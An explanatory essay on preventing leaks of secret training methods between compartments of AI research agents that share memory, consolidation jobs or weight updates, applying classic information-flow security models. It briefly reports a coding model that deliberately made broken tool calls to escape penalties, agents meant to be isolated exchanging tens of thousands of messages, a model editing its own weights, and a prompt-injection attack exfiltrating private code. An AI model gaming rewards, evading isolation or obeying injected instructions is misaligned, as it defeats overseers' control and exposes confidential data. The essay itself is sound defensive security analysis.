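# Continual Learning and Shared Memory in Partitioned AI Research Agents

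## Research agents that each know one part of a secret

In a partitioned research system, a laboratory divides confidential work among AI agents so that each sees only part of it. Intelligence services have long divided secrets among people in the same way. The method looks stronger with AI agents than with people, because a language model with fixed weights keeps no memory of a session after it ends. Continual learning, which lets a model keep learning after its initial training, removes this advantage, as does a memory shared by several agents.

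### What an instance knows when it starts

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and estimates which piece of text should follow. Training sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine what the function does. Current models have billions of them. RAND, an American policy research institute, described weights in a 2024 report on how to protect them as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The same file of weights encodes French grammar, the rules of chess and the textbook way to train a neural network.

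To use the model, an operator loads the file and starts a running copy, called an instance. The operator can start forty instances from one file. Each has its own context, meaning the text in front of it during a session: instructions, files, the results of tools, and whatever it has written so far. The instance reads its context and adds to it, but ordinary use writes nothing back into the weights. When the session closes and the context goes, the next session begins from the same file and therefore with the same knowledge. An instance that spent a week finding out why a training run fails will know nothing about it on Monday, unless somebody kept the notes and puts them into the new context. (Two instances may still answer the same question differently, since the software usually picks each word partly at random. They draw on the same knowledge all the same.)

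*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) describes agentic systems as language models joined to knowledge retrieval, persistent memory and tools. In a typical agent, these components all work through the instance's context. A search program copies documents into it, and tools add their results. The software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved documents into one stream of text, and the model runs the same computation over all of it. Nothing in that stream proves where a sentence came from, so the agent may obey an instruction planted in a hostile document and hand over files.

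Bhattarai and Vu grant that training makes such attacks succeed less often, but they claim that training alone cannot rule them out. Their proof is only a sketch, though the practical lesson does not need much more than that. Whoever designs a partition should assume that an instance may disclose anything it knows, which leaves the designer to control what it knows.

### Algorithmic secrets

A laboratory that wants to protect its lead must guard both its model weights and the knowledge of how to produce them. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) calls this knowledge "algorithmic insights", which it defines as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system. The term covers methods for the main training run, methods that developers apply afterwards, and ways of running the finished model more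 cheaply or better. It excludes the weights themselves, raw datasets, and general machine-learning knowledge that is already public. An algorithmic secret is an algorithmic insight that its owner keeps confidential.

Somebody who steals a model's weights can run it the same day, while a stolen method is worth nothing until the thief has chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them. But the method also works for later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months, or roughly a factor of three a year. On that trend, a laboratory one year ahead in its methods gets about as much from its computers as a rival with three times as many.

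These secrets are hard to protect because they are small. A weights file is large and can stay on a few guarded servers, but a method may fit into a sentence. Even a long research campaign can often be reduced to a short list of choices that would let a competent engineer reproduce the result. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart called algorithmic secrets much harder to protect than weights, since they can amount to a couple of lines of code. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an insight as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Monitoring for large data transfers, though sensible for protecting weights, will therefore miss most leaks of these secrets.

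The two kinds of asset also overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues briefly note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. A model that learns from documents that describe a secret method is a more direct concern, because someone may be able to recover the method by asking the model.

Their main answer is compartmentalisation, because a thief who breaks into one compartment gets only a subset of the secrets, and fewer people know all of them. They illustrate it with an invented researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how another team's training recipe depends on that data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At the third of RAND's five security levels, a person cleared for the recipe writes her a summary that omits the techniques and settings, and a monitoring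 system logs the transfer. At the fifth level, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe, and the summary is carried on removable media under a two-person rule.

This framework rests on a literature scan and the judgment of 20 experts, most of them from security and only one from AI research. Nobody measured how often secrets leaked under each arrangement. The framework also treats people as the main holders of secrets, which explains some of its most burdensome demands. At the fifth level, staff may not hold two top compartments at once, and those who move between compartments go through a cooling-off period because they remember what they learned in the old one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that the rule of one compartment per person is particularly hard on AI research, where people often need to combine findings from several fields.

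Instances with frozen weights seem to avoid the problem. The operator can close a session in one compartment and start a new one in another a minute later, from the same weights file, with no cooling-off period. Developers also have an ordinary reason to divide research among several agents, since a long project produces more text than one context can hold. A laboratory that already gives its agents separate jobs may feel that secrecy takes little extra work.

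### A recipe in four parts

Suppose a laboratory has found a way to train a given model with far less computation than its rivals need. The recipe, meaning the full set of findings and settings it wants to keep secret, has four parts.

| Part | Content | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|
| A | Data mixture | Which kinds of text go into training, in what proportions and in what order |
| B | Architecture change | An alteration to the structure of the network |
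| C | Optimiser schedule | How large a step the training procedure takes when it adjusts the weights, from the first day of training to the last |
| D | Reinforcement-learning environments | Simulated tasks with automatic scoring, in which the model learns by trial after its main training |

(The texts in part A are raw data and fall outside RAND's definition. The proportions and the filtering are an insight.)

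The laboratory sets up four compartments, one for each part. A compartment is a group of instances cleared to know the same part or parts and no others. Each compartment has ten instances, and all forty start from the same weights. Instances in the same compartment may share what they know freely, so the ten in compartment A may trade notes on data mixtures. Information about the parts should not pass between compartments. Of the 780 possible pairs of instances, 600 join two different compartments, and the partition has to hold for each of them. A single file that all forty instances can read and write would connect all 600 pairs.

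The instances in A test their mixtures on small models with a publicly known architecture and schedule, so they can do useful work without B or C. Someone still has to put the recipe together for the real training run. RAND's third level includes a suitable measure, in which build software assembles the sensitive components only when a specific job runs, then removes the assembled copy or restricts access to it. In the example, no agent takes part in that step.

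### The assumption and its three conditions

The whole arrangement depends on one formula:

**what an instance knows = its base weights + its context**

The plus sign needs some care because an instance can draw inferences from what it has. An optimiser schedule with unusually small steps at the start may hint that the architecture in part B is unstable early in training, and separating the compartments can't remove a hint that part C itself contains. The isolation guarantee, the stated limit on what an instance can learn about parts outside its compartment, has to allow for such inferences. For compartment C, a workable guarantee would be that no instance there can describe part B any better than a fresh copy of the base model that has read part C and no other secret. This also allows for lucky guesses from public knowledge, since the fresh copy can make them too.

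For the formula to deliver such a guarantee, three conditions must hold while the agents work.

- **Frozen weights.** Nothing that an instance does or reads changes the weights that any instance runs on.
- **Clean start.** Each session opens with a context that contains only public material and material from its own compartment.
- **No shared writing.** No instance can write to a place from which an instance in another compartment reads. Common material that nobody in the system can alter, such as a programming manual, does no harm if it contains none of the four parts.

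These conditions stop knowledge from spreading, but they don't help if the base weights contain the recipe from the outset, which is a realistic danger. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Google encourages its engineers to use Gemini for Google, an internal coding assistant trained on proprietary material. If a laboratory used such a model as the base for all forty instances, and its training material included notes on part B, every compartment would start with some knowledge of B. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the same kind of leak among human staff, where an assistant that has trained on the whole codebase, or can search it, may suggest code from repositories that its user has no permission to open.

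Three forms of deployment-time learning can make the conditions fail. Deployment-time learning is any lasting change a system makes to its memory or weights from the work it does in use. Some products already learn this way.

- **Common memory.** Agents save notes in a memory store, a set of files or a database that outlasts the session, and instances in other compartments read them, as when the research assistant in one of Bhattarai and Vu's scenarios records a crystallographer's methods in a group "playbook" and later summarises them for a colleague.
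- **Shared weight updates.** The laboratory adjusts the weights while the agents are at work, using what happened in several compartments, and gives the same adjusted weights to all of them.
- **Later training on trajectories.** The laboratory keeps the trajectories, which are the full records of the agents' runs, and trains the next model on them, so that the weights stay frozen for the whole project and the next project begins with all four parts in the base.

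With any of these in place, an instance knows what is in its base weights and its own context, plus what later training added to the weights and what other instances wrote where it can read. Some of this information comes from other compartments, so somebody has to label data, memory and weights to track which parts of the secret they may contain.

Existing security advice covers only some of this. From its second level upward, RAND's framework requires a review before anyone trains a model on material that contains insights, and restricts the resulting model to use "within the same security boundary". If that boundary is the edge of the company, a laboratory may train one model on the trajectories of all four compartments, give it to all forty agents, and comply with the rule. Sharing that model would break the rule if the boundary were the edge of each compartment. The measure's stated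 purpose is to keep insights out of models with externally exposed outputs, so the company-wide reading is the natural one, but a partition requires the compartment-level reading.

### Who might want the other parts

The concern throughout is loss of secrecy, which happens when a person or an AI instance learns a part of the secret they should not know. Sabotage is a separate problem. An attacker who plants false results in a shared memory to ruin a training run does harm but does not expose a secret. RAND's report makes the same distinction and covers other kinds of damage only where they affect confidentiality. For example, it covers poisoned training data meant to make a model copy secrets to a poorly guarded location when it encounters a trigger.

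An outsider may capture one agent's session through a stolen password or a document with hidden instructions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration, CamoLeak, in which researchers used injected instructions to make GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, reveal source code and keys from private repositories. An intruder who captures a session gets its context and can also ask questions to draw out what the weights contain. If the three conditions hold, a captured session in compartment C yields part C and perhaps a few hints. If the agents have been learning from one another, the intruder may get much more without breaking into a second compartment.

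An insider cleared for one compartment is harder to notice, because their job involves questioning the agents. An employee in compartment A can talk to its ten instances for months and occasionally ask about architecture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put insiders in the third of their five classes of adversary, alongside crime syndicates, because insiders' greater access roughly makes up for their fewer resources. They write that by their fourth level, no single insider should be able to reach a complete set of insights. An assistant whose memory or weights draw on all four compartments would defeat that aim, even if nobody forged a permission.

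An agent may also collect the parts of the secret itself, even without bad intentions. In Bhattarai and Vu's account, an agent writes to memory whatever improves its performance and cannot tell what is safe to share. An agent in compartment C that finds a note on the new architecture will probably use it, because the note helps. A model might also gather the parts for its own ends. When RAND's researchers sorted their workshop notes, they had a category for this called "misaligned AI exfiltration", but none of the 44 attack vectors in their final list describes a model acting on its own account. That is a serious gap for a partition among agents. The agents being kept apart also do the work, read the files and write the notes, so the separation has to hold even when one of them tries to get around it.

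## Listing what the agents share and learn from

To check whether the three conditions hold, the designer first has to list the carriers, meaning all the places that can hold information from an agent's work. The list should show who writes to each carrier, who reads from it, how long its contents last and whether a person can read them. Readability matters because a reviewer can delete a sentence about part B from a notes file but can't find that information by looking through a file of weights.

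*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It suggests asking of each stored item what entitles it to influence an action, who may use it, whether anyone can revise it, where it came from, whether its effects can be undone, and whether the agent should treat it as evidence or as an order. For secrecy, the questions about users and origin matter most. By the survey's coding, the literature has more on storing and retrieving information than on governing it.

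### From the context to the training archive

An instance's **context** has the shortest life, ending when the session closes. It stays private only if nobody passes it on, which is less common than one might expect. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a feature in which a lead agent splits a job among specialist agents. The specialists work on a shared filesystem and contribute to the lead agent's context, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). A lead agent that directed all four compartments in the recipe example would soon have all four parts in its context.

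A **prompt cache** saves computation when many requests begin with the same long text. The server keeps the intermediate numbers from its first pass over that text and reuses them for minutes or hours. People cannot read these numbers, and the cache does not show one instance's text to another, since it only helps requests that already contain the same text. But the server answers those requests faster, so if all forty instances share one cache, an instance that can time its requests could guess a text and test whether another compartment has recently sent it. This channel is very narrow, and a separate cache for each compartment closes it.

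**Project files** include code, experiment logs and the standing instructions that coding agents load when they start. They last as long as the project, and the version history keeps deleted lines. Even a one-line description of a change, such as "smaller early steps, new attention block diverges", can disclose a secret. **Package repositories**, from which agents install software, usually serve the whole company, so the designer has to check that agents cannot write to them.

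**Memory stores** hold notes that agents write for later sessions. **Skill libraries** are similar but hold procedures, written as instructions or scripts. A reviewer who looks for sentences about secrets may overlook a script called "launch a stable training run" whose default values are the optimiser schedule from part C.

An **adapter** is a small set of added weights, trained separately and attached to an unchanged base model. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and says its file is about the size of a short phone video. Adapters are an ordinary commercial product, and Google lets Vertex AI customers use them to adjust Gemini models. Adapters are not human-readable, but because each one is a separate file, the operator can attach it in one compartment and withhold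 it from the others. Google's experimental Titans design is somewhere between an adapter and a memory store. In Titans, a small module changes its own weights while the model runs, and the main model stays frozen. If an operator saved that module after a session, it would carry an unreadable memory into the next one.

All forty instances load the same **base weights**, which last until the laboratory replaces them. The **training archive**, where the laboratory keeps trajectories, can outlast several models. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* notes that session transcripts on its agent platform persist until the customer deletes them. A person can read any one transcript, but there are too many to read them all. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering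 at Anthropic in August. An archive that mixes trajectories from different compartments does no harm until somebody reads it or trains a model on it.

### Anthropic's memory stores

On Anthropic's platform for hosted agents, the developer creates a memory store, gives it a name and a description, and may put documents in it. The developer can attach up to eight stores when opening a session, but cannot add or remove any later. Each store appears to the agent as a folder, and the platform adds a note to the agent's instructions explaining where the folder is and what it contains. The agent reads and edits these files with the same tools it uses for any other files. Whatever it writes goes back to the store and reaches every other session that shares it.

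The developer chooses the access for each store when attaching it. With read-only access, the filesystem rejects writes even if the agent ignores its instructions. The default allows both reading and writing, so a developer who attaches one common store to all forty sessions without changing the default breaks the rule against shared writing. Read-only access blocks the flow of information in only one direction. If compartment A can write to a store that compartment C can only read, C cannot use the store to pass information to A, but it can learn all of part A.

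Every change to a file creates a new version that records which session made it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* presents this log as a way to find out which agent and session a memory came from. Old versions last 30 days, or longer if they are recent versions of a file still in use, so a laboratory that wants to investigate a leak months later has to export them in time. The version history shows only who changed a file, so an investigator who wants to know who read it has to check the recorded events of each session.

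Developers can remove text from an old version while keeping the record of who wrote it and when. They need to separately delete the transcripts of any sessions that have already read the text.

By late 2026 this kind of learning was routine. Memory stores were in public beta, and Anthropic listed Netflix and Rakuten among the companies using them. One customer credited the feature with putting "continuous learning into production at scale", although it does not change the model's weights.

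### Dreaming

When many sessions write notes, the notes tend to pile up, repeat one another and go out of date. To address this, a consolidation job reads many sessions or notes and rewrites them as a shorter shared memory. Anthropic calls its version "dreaming", and it was still a research preview in November 2026. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes the job as follows.

1. The developer selects one existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, and may add instructions about what to concentrate on.
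2. The platform copies the store. It never alters the original.
3. A Claude model reads the store and the transcripts. In the copy, it merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights that it has drawn from the sessions. This usually takes between a few minutes and a few hours.
4. The developer reviews the new store, then attaches it to future sessions or discards it.

The review in step 4 is optional, because Anthropic also lets customers have dreaming update the memory automatically.

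Anthropic advertises dreaming as a way to find patterns "that a single agent can't see on its own", such as recurring mistakes and working methods that several agents have arrived at separately. Harvey, a legal-software company, reported completion rates about six times higher with it. In a partitioned laboratory, this ability can leak information between compartments. A dream over sessions from compartments B and C could reveal that the new architecture needs the unusual schedule, which no agent in either compartment could have worked out, and record it where both can read it. A dream can cover up to one hundred sessions, so if each of the forty instances ran one session a day, a single dream could take in two full days of the whole project's work.

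Here the developer keeps compartments apart by choosing which sessions to include. The optional instructions are a poor substitute. They can steer the job towards or away from a subject, but Anthropic warns that instructions to change particular lines generally have no effect. An instruction to leave out part B might work most of the time, but that isn't enough when a single sentence could reveal the secret.

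Dreaming also leaves its own records. When a dreaming job ends, the platform archives the transcript of the session that ran it, and a failed or canceled job also leaves a half-finished store. Both can contain material from every session the job had read, so both belong in the inventory.

### A new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, changes the weights of its coding model, Composer, by training it on the work it does for users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company does this with reinforcement learning, in which a training program strengthens behaviour that earns a high score.

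Each cycle begins with billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from users' interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved version of the weights). Cursor's software turns users' responses into rewards, which the training program uses to adjust all of the model's weights and produce a new checkpoint. Cursor tests the new checkpoint to check that nothing has got significantly worse, and releases it to users if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions in a day. The short cycle also helps the training, because the data comes from almost the same model that the program is adjusting.

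Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor reported them itself, without margins of error. But they come from real use and show that regular weight updates from deployment are practical at scale.

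Although a reward is only a number, the update makes rewarded text more likely, and that text comes from users' projects. Jackson and colleagues do not report whether this makes it easier for one customer to extract details of another's code. If a laboratory ran the same loop over its forty research agents, each of its four compartments would receive new weights several times a day, shaped by all four compartments.

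Relying on filters that keep certain trajectories out of training would also be unwise. At first, Cursor discarded every example in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because the discarded run brought no penalty. A model may learn to exploit a similar gap in a laboratory's filter.

Cursor is looking into versions of Composer for particular organisations, and the same pipeline could presumably produce one checkpoint per compartment. Others want to provide this kind of training as a service. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents such a service for agents that have to adapt from their own accumulated experience.

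Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes continual learning as merging training and deployment into one ongoing process. An inventory entry for "base weights" therefore also needs a version number and a time, because a model examined in the morning may have changed by the afternoon.

### Weight updates at the large laboratories

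S&P Global (2026) noted in February that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights while they answer requests. The publication Transformer wrote the same about frontier models, and explained that Claude's apparent memory of a user comes from a separate database. Cursor is an exception in that it does update weights during use.

A laboratory that always moves its agents to the newest model will replace their weights several times in a long project, even if the weights stay frozen between releases. Anthropic's dreaming job supports ten models, including four versions of Claude Opus, from 4.7 to 5.5. Each new model the laboratory adopts may have learned from work that agents did using its predecessor.

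Outsiders usually can't tell whether it has. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), complains that laboratories throw away what their models could learn from customers, even though 30 to 50% of their computing goes into serving models. He says less about the laboratories' own research agents, which matter more for algorithmic secrets. Anthropic has disclosed how many such agents it runs and that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Public accounts leave open whether Anthropic trains later models on those agents' trajectories, how often it changes the checkpoint they use, and whether they write to a common memory. An outsider who has to judge a partition should ask for these three facts in writing, and a designer inside the company can ask the team that runs the training.

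An agent may also edit weights without a training job. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a November experiment in which researchers gave a model with 27 billion weights access to its own file and practice math problems. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions that the researchers reported for this version of the experiment, and three smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody had replicated the result by the end of that month, and the gains did not accumulate because every session began from the original weights. The method is far from routine, but agents that do AI research often need access to the weights of experimental models. The inventory should therefore count any agent that can write to a checkpoint file as a writer of those weights.

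### Whether weights need to learn in use

Researchers disagree about whether agents can learn all they need from text. If they can, a laboratory can keep their weights frozen and lose little.

Patel favours learning in the weights but gives a fair account of the case for learning in context. New employees often need six months to become useful, and a model with a long enough context could keep six months of work available to it. *When Memories Get Good* similarly argues that context combined with memory will probably replace weight updates for most practical purposes, partly because updating a model as it runs tends to cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old knowledge. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted in Transformer, thinks larger systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,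 takes an intermediate view in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, placing learning within the context between people's short-term and long-term learning.

Patel counters that a context cannot keep growing with every user and every lesson. People compress what they learn, and he thinks this helps them generalise. He also points out that much valuable experience is hard to simulate. A thousand copies of a model can attempt the same programming task in parallel, but nobody can rerun a court case or a company's first year a thousand times, so a model would have to learn from a few real examples.

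The disagreement is about how much a written summary loses. Ding and colleagues warn that consolidation can drop the exact name or date that a later task needs, even when the summary still scores well on general recall. Text should preserve experimental settings and lists of failed runs quite well. It may not preserve the judgement a researcher gains from watching hundreds of training runs, and nobody has shown convincingly that a notes file can pass that on. For a recipe like the one in the example, text would probably contain most of what the agents need, but also most of what the laboratory wants to hide.

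Staff at Anthropic expected quick progress on this. In August 2025, Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" during 2026. By late November 2026, there was no public evidence that any frontier model kept updating its weights from everyday use, and in his June essay Patel still treated this as a future breakthrough. If Douglas meant learning in the weights, his forecast had not yet publicly come true. The forecast looks better if memory stores and dreaming count, but his wording doesn't settle whether they do.

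Opinions differ on how soon AI systems will learn in their weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang* argues that this may be closer than most people assume. In *Perspectives on Continual Learning*, a very small survey from 2026, five of seven respondents put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50%, but four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI systems would be continual learners. A partition meant to last for years should have a plan for both kinds of learning.

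### Channels missing from the list

An inventory normally begins with what the engineers intended to build, but agents may find other ways to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The investigation was done for METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

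To find such channels, the designer should start from everything an agent can reach from its own machine, rather than from the architecture diagram. For each service, the designer should check whether anything one agent does there changes what another agent can observe. With ordinary tools, it often does. A shared job queue may show every agent the names of experiments, and a results page may show when one compartment's scores jumped.

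Supervision also creates paths between compartments. A model that monitors all forty instances reads all four parts, and if it keeps notes or sends its findings back to the agents, it needs its own entry in the inventory. So does an engineer who helps several compartments and copies a useful instruction from one to another.

No search of this kind can prove that the inventory is complete, so it is safer to block every connection missing from it than to allow every connection that nobody has yet found to be dangerous.

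### An inventory for the four-part recipe

Suppose the laboratory with the four-part recipe gives each compartment its own code repository and memory store. To stop its agents from repeating one another's mistakes, it adds a common store for engineering tips and runs a dreaming job every weekend over sessions from all four compartments. Its inventory might look like this.

| Carrier | Who writes | Who reads | How long it lasts | Can a person read it? |
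|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context of each session | The operator, the tools and the instance | That instance | Until the session closes | Yes |
| Prompt cache, shared by all | The server software, from all forty instances' requests | The server software, for all forty instances | Minutes to hours | No |
| Job queue, shared by all | All forty instances, through the names of their experiments | All forty instances | 90 days | Yes |
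| Code and experiment logs, one repository per compartment | The compartment's ten instances | The same ten | The whole project, including deleted lines | Yes |
| Package repository | Engineers | All forty instances | Years | Yes, though few people look |
| Memory stores, one per compartment | The compartment's ten instances | The same ten | Until deletion; old versions for 30 days or more | Yes |
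| Common store for engineering tips | All forty instances | All forty instances, and the dreaming job | Until a new store replaces it | Yes |
| New common store after each weekend | The dreaming job | All forty instances from Monday | Until the next weekend's store replaces it | Yes |
| Transcript of the dreaming job | The platform | Engineers | Until deletion | Yes |
| Skill library | Instances propose, an engineer approves | All forty instances | Until removal | Yes, including the scripts |
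| Adapters, one per compartment | A training job on that compartment's trajectories | The compartment's ten instances | Until deletion | No |
| Base weights | The training team | All forty instances | Until the next model | No |
| Training archive | Logging software, from all forty instances | Monitors, the dreaming job and the training team | Until deletion | Yes, but nobody can read all of it |

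The common store and the job queue clearly break the rule against shared writing. Through the queue, an instance in A can see the names that instances in C give their experiments. The dreaming job also breaks the rule, but this is easier to miss because no research agent writes to the store it produces. Every Monday, all forty instances start work with notes from that store, which are drawn from all four compartments.

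## Working out which parts each agent can reach

The inventory lists who writes to each carrier and who reads from it, but information can pass through several carriers. A finding from compartment A may go into a tip, then into the store that the dreaming job produces, and then into a session in compartment C. With forty instances, nobody can trace all these routes by eye. Methods for doing this systematically date from the 1970s and 1980s, when the US military wanted to keep documents with different levels of secrecy on one shared computer.

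### Noninterference

A designer first needs an exact definition of what it means for part A to stay out of compartment C. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) provides one, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Their definition treats the system as a machine that receives commands. Let w be the list of all commands so far, in order, with the user who gave each one. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every possible list w and every user u in H,

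**what u sees after w = what u sees after w with all of G's commands deleted**

When the secret is a recipe, changing the recipe is a more useful test than deleting the people who work on it. The test compares two imagined runs of the whole project that differ only in the data mixture in part A. Parts B, C and D stay the same, as do the random numbers that the instances use to pick words. Part A does not interfere with compartment C if every instance in C sees exactly the same text in both runs, for any two mixtures. The shared job queue fails this test because a new mixture leads to experiments with new names.

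Noninterference is stricter than the isolation guarantee for compartment C, which limits only how well an instance can describe the other parts. A queue that moved slightly faster with one mixture than with another would break noninterference even if nobody could deduce anything from the difference. Noninterference is also hard to test, because testing it means comparing pairs of runs, and a laboratory normally has the log of only one.

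Goguen and Meseguer leave out anything a user can deduce from information the user is allowed to have. This suits the recipe because its guarantee already permits any hints about part B that part C contains.

### No reading up, no writing down

Designers need rules to achieve the goal of noninterference. The best-known rules come from the Bell-LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the research organisation MITRE with Air Force funding. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, reduces the model to two rules: users may not read information classified above their clearance, and they may not lower the classification of information by writing it somewhere less secret.

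"Above" needs a definition once labels include compartments. A military label has a level, such as secret or top secret, and a set of compartments. One label is at least as high as another if its level is at least as high and its set includes all of the other's compartments. The four parts of the recipe are equally secret, so only the sets matter. The label {A, B} is above {A}, but neither {A} nor {B} is above the other.

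If the common store for engineering tips has an empty label, all forty instances may read it, but an instance that knows part A may not write to it. If its label is {A, B, C, D}, all of them may write to it but none may read it. No label lets instances from two compartments both read and write to the store, so it cannot exist in its present form under Bell-LaPadula.

That would also stop a harmless tip about a faulty graphics driver. Landwehr's main criticism of the model was that it forbids many safe operations. Its inventors therefore exempted some programs, called "trusted subjects", from the rule on writing, but gave little guidance on which programs to trust. The engineer who approves new skills for all forty instances would need such an exemption. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, studied policies that fit this case, in which compartment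 A may send material to a reviewer and the reviewer may send material to compartment C, but A may not send anything to C directly.

An older rule bases a new file's label on the files the job has already opened. In the late 1960s, the System Development Corporation built ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that ran at several sites in the Pentagon. For each job, ADEPT-50 tracked the highest security level among the files opened since log-in, along with every compartment those files belonged to. It gave this combined label to every new file the job created. The label was called the high-water mark because it could rise during a run but never fall.

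The same rule suits language models. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that an ordinary program's code shows which inputs affect which outputs, but nobody can yet trace this for a language model, so the only safe assumption is that every output carries the labels of all the inputs. *SPA* (2026) describes agent systems that combine the labels of everything the model has seen and check each later tool call against the combined labels. *APPA* (2026) applies the same rule to lists of permitted readers. When an agent combines two sources, only readers on both lists may see the result. In the four-part example, a note that draws on parts A and B would have no permitted reader among the forty instances.

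With high-water marks, one secret file can raise the label on a whole day's work. People then get used to lowering labels by hand, and Landwehr warned that this makes mistakes and deliberate leaks harder to notice. ADEPT-50 applied the high-water mark only to new files, so a malicious program could copy secret text into an existing unclassified file. A memory store is also an existing file, so its label has to be updated every time an instance writes to it.

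### Harmless items that are secret together

Some information is secret only when combined, which designers of databases that hold several levels of secrecy call the aggregation problem. In Landwehr's example, a picture of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon" could each be unclassified alone but might be top secret together. Computers make the problem worse because a single query can collect facts from sources that nobody would have searched by hand.

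The recipe is partitioned under an aggregation rule, which is meant to prevent any instance, or anyone who captures one, from collecting all four parts. Ten instances know each part, and the laboratory accepts that one of them may disclose it. Whether an instance can safely see a note on part D therefore depends on what that instance has already learned, so the note's label alone is not enough to decide.

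Ordinary access controls do not track what a reader has already received. *Secure Databases* (1979) objected that even sophisticated ones "have no notion of a history of information already given out". Noninterference in its original form does not deal with aggregation. Foley (1992) later proposed a notation for policies with aggregation exceptions and defined its meaning in terms of noninterference, so such policies can at least be stated precisely. To enforce them, the system must remember what each reader has received.

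Suppose the laboratory has a few troubleshooting instances and allows each to see two parts per session. One instance works with parts A and B on Monday and parts C and D on Tuesday. If every session starts with no memory of earlier ones, the limit works because the instance loses Monday's information when that session ends. If the instance keeps notes in a memory store, it has the whole recipe on Tuesday, even though each session stayed within its limit.

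A software control can make this mistake if its records end with the session. According to *MemLineage* (2026), an agent planner called Fides tracks labels during a run and erases them when the run ends. MemLineage instead attaches the label to the memory entry, so it survives into later sessions. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) also gives each entry a permanent label when it is written. It proves that an attacker who plants text in memory during one session cannot use it to send data out in a later one, if the software blocks outgoing actions in any session that has read a marked entry. The proof uses a single mark and a partition needs four labels, but those labels must also persist across sessions.

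### Following the labels through the system

With lasting labels, the designer can calculate which parts may have reached each instance.

1. Draw every session and every carrier as a point. Add an arrow for each write, from the session to the carrier, and for each read, from the carrier to the session.
2. Give every source its label. The files on the data mixture get {A}, and public manuals get an empty label.
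3. Go through the reads and writes in time order. At each write, add the writer's labels to the carrier. At each read, add the carrier's labels to the reader. A new session starts with the labels of its weights and of everything the operator loads into its context.
4. Flag any point with a label outside its clearance, since that breaks the isolation guarantee. Flag separately any point that carries all four labels, since it may contain the whole recipe.

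Here is one day in the common store, which starts empty.

| Time | Event | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | An instance in A writes a tip | Store: A |
| 10:00 | An instance in B reads the store | Instance in B: A, B |
| 11:00 | The same instance in B writes a tip | Store: A, B |
| 12:00 | An instance in C reads the store | Instance in C: A, B, C |
| 13:00 | The same instance in C writes a tip | Store: A, B, C |
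| 14:00 | An instance in D reads the store | Instance in D: A, B, C, D |

After five hours, the store held enough for one reader to have all four labels. The instance in B carries only {A, B}, because it read the store before the instance in C wrote to it. A diagram without times would show it carrying C as well. Goguen and Meseguer complained that methods that simply join all the possible flows produce many cases that cannot occur. Following the order of events removes some of these cases.

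Critics made a similar objection to take-grant models, which use graphs to work out who can gain access to a file. These models assume that a user who can share a file will eventually do so, so in a realistic system everyone may seem able to reach everything. Landwehr thought the assumption reasonable when users cannot be trusted. It is reasonable here too, because an instance may disclose anything it knows.

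The designer can choose, to some extent, how finely to label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the choice as an open difficulty, because a model reads its context as one stream that may mix several sources. Labeling individual notes would still help. For example, if the instance in D read only the 9:00 tip, it would end the day with {A, D}.

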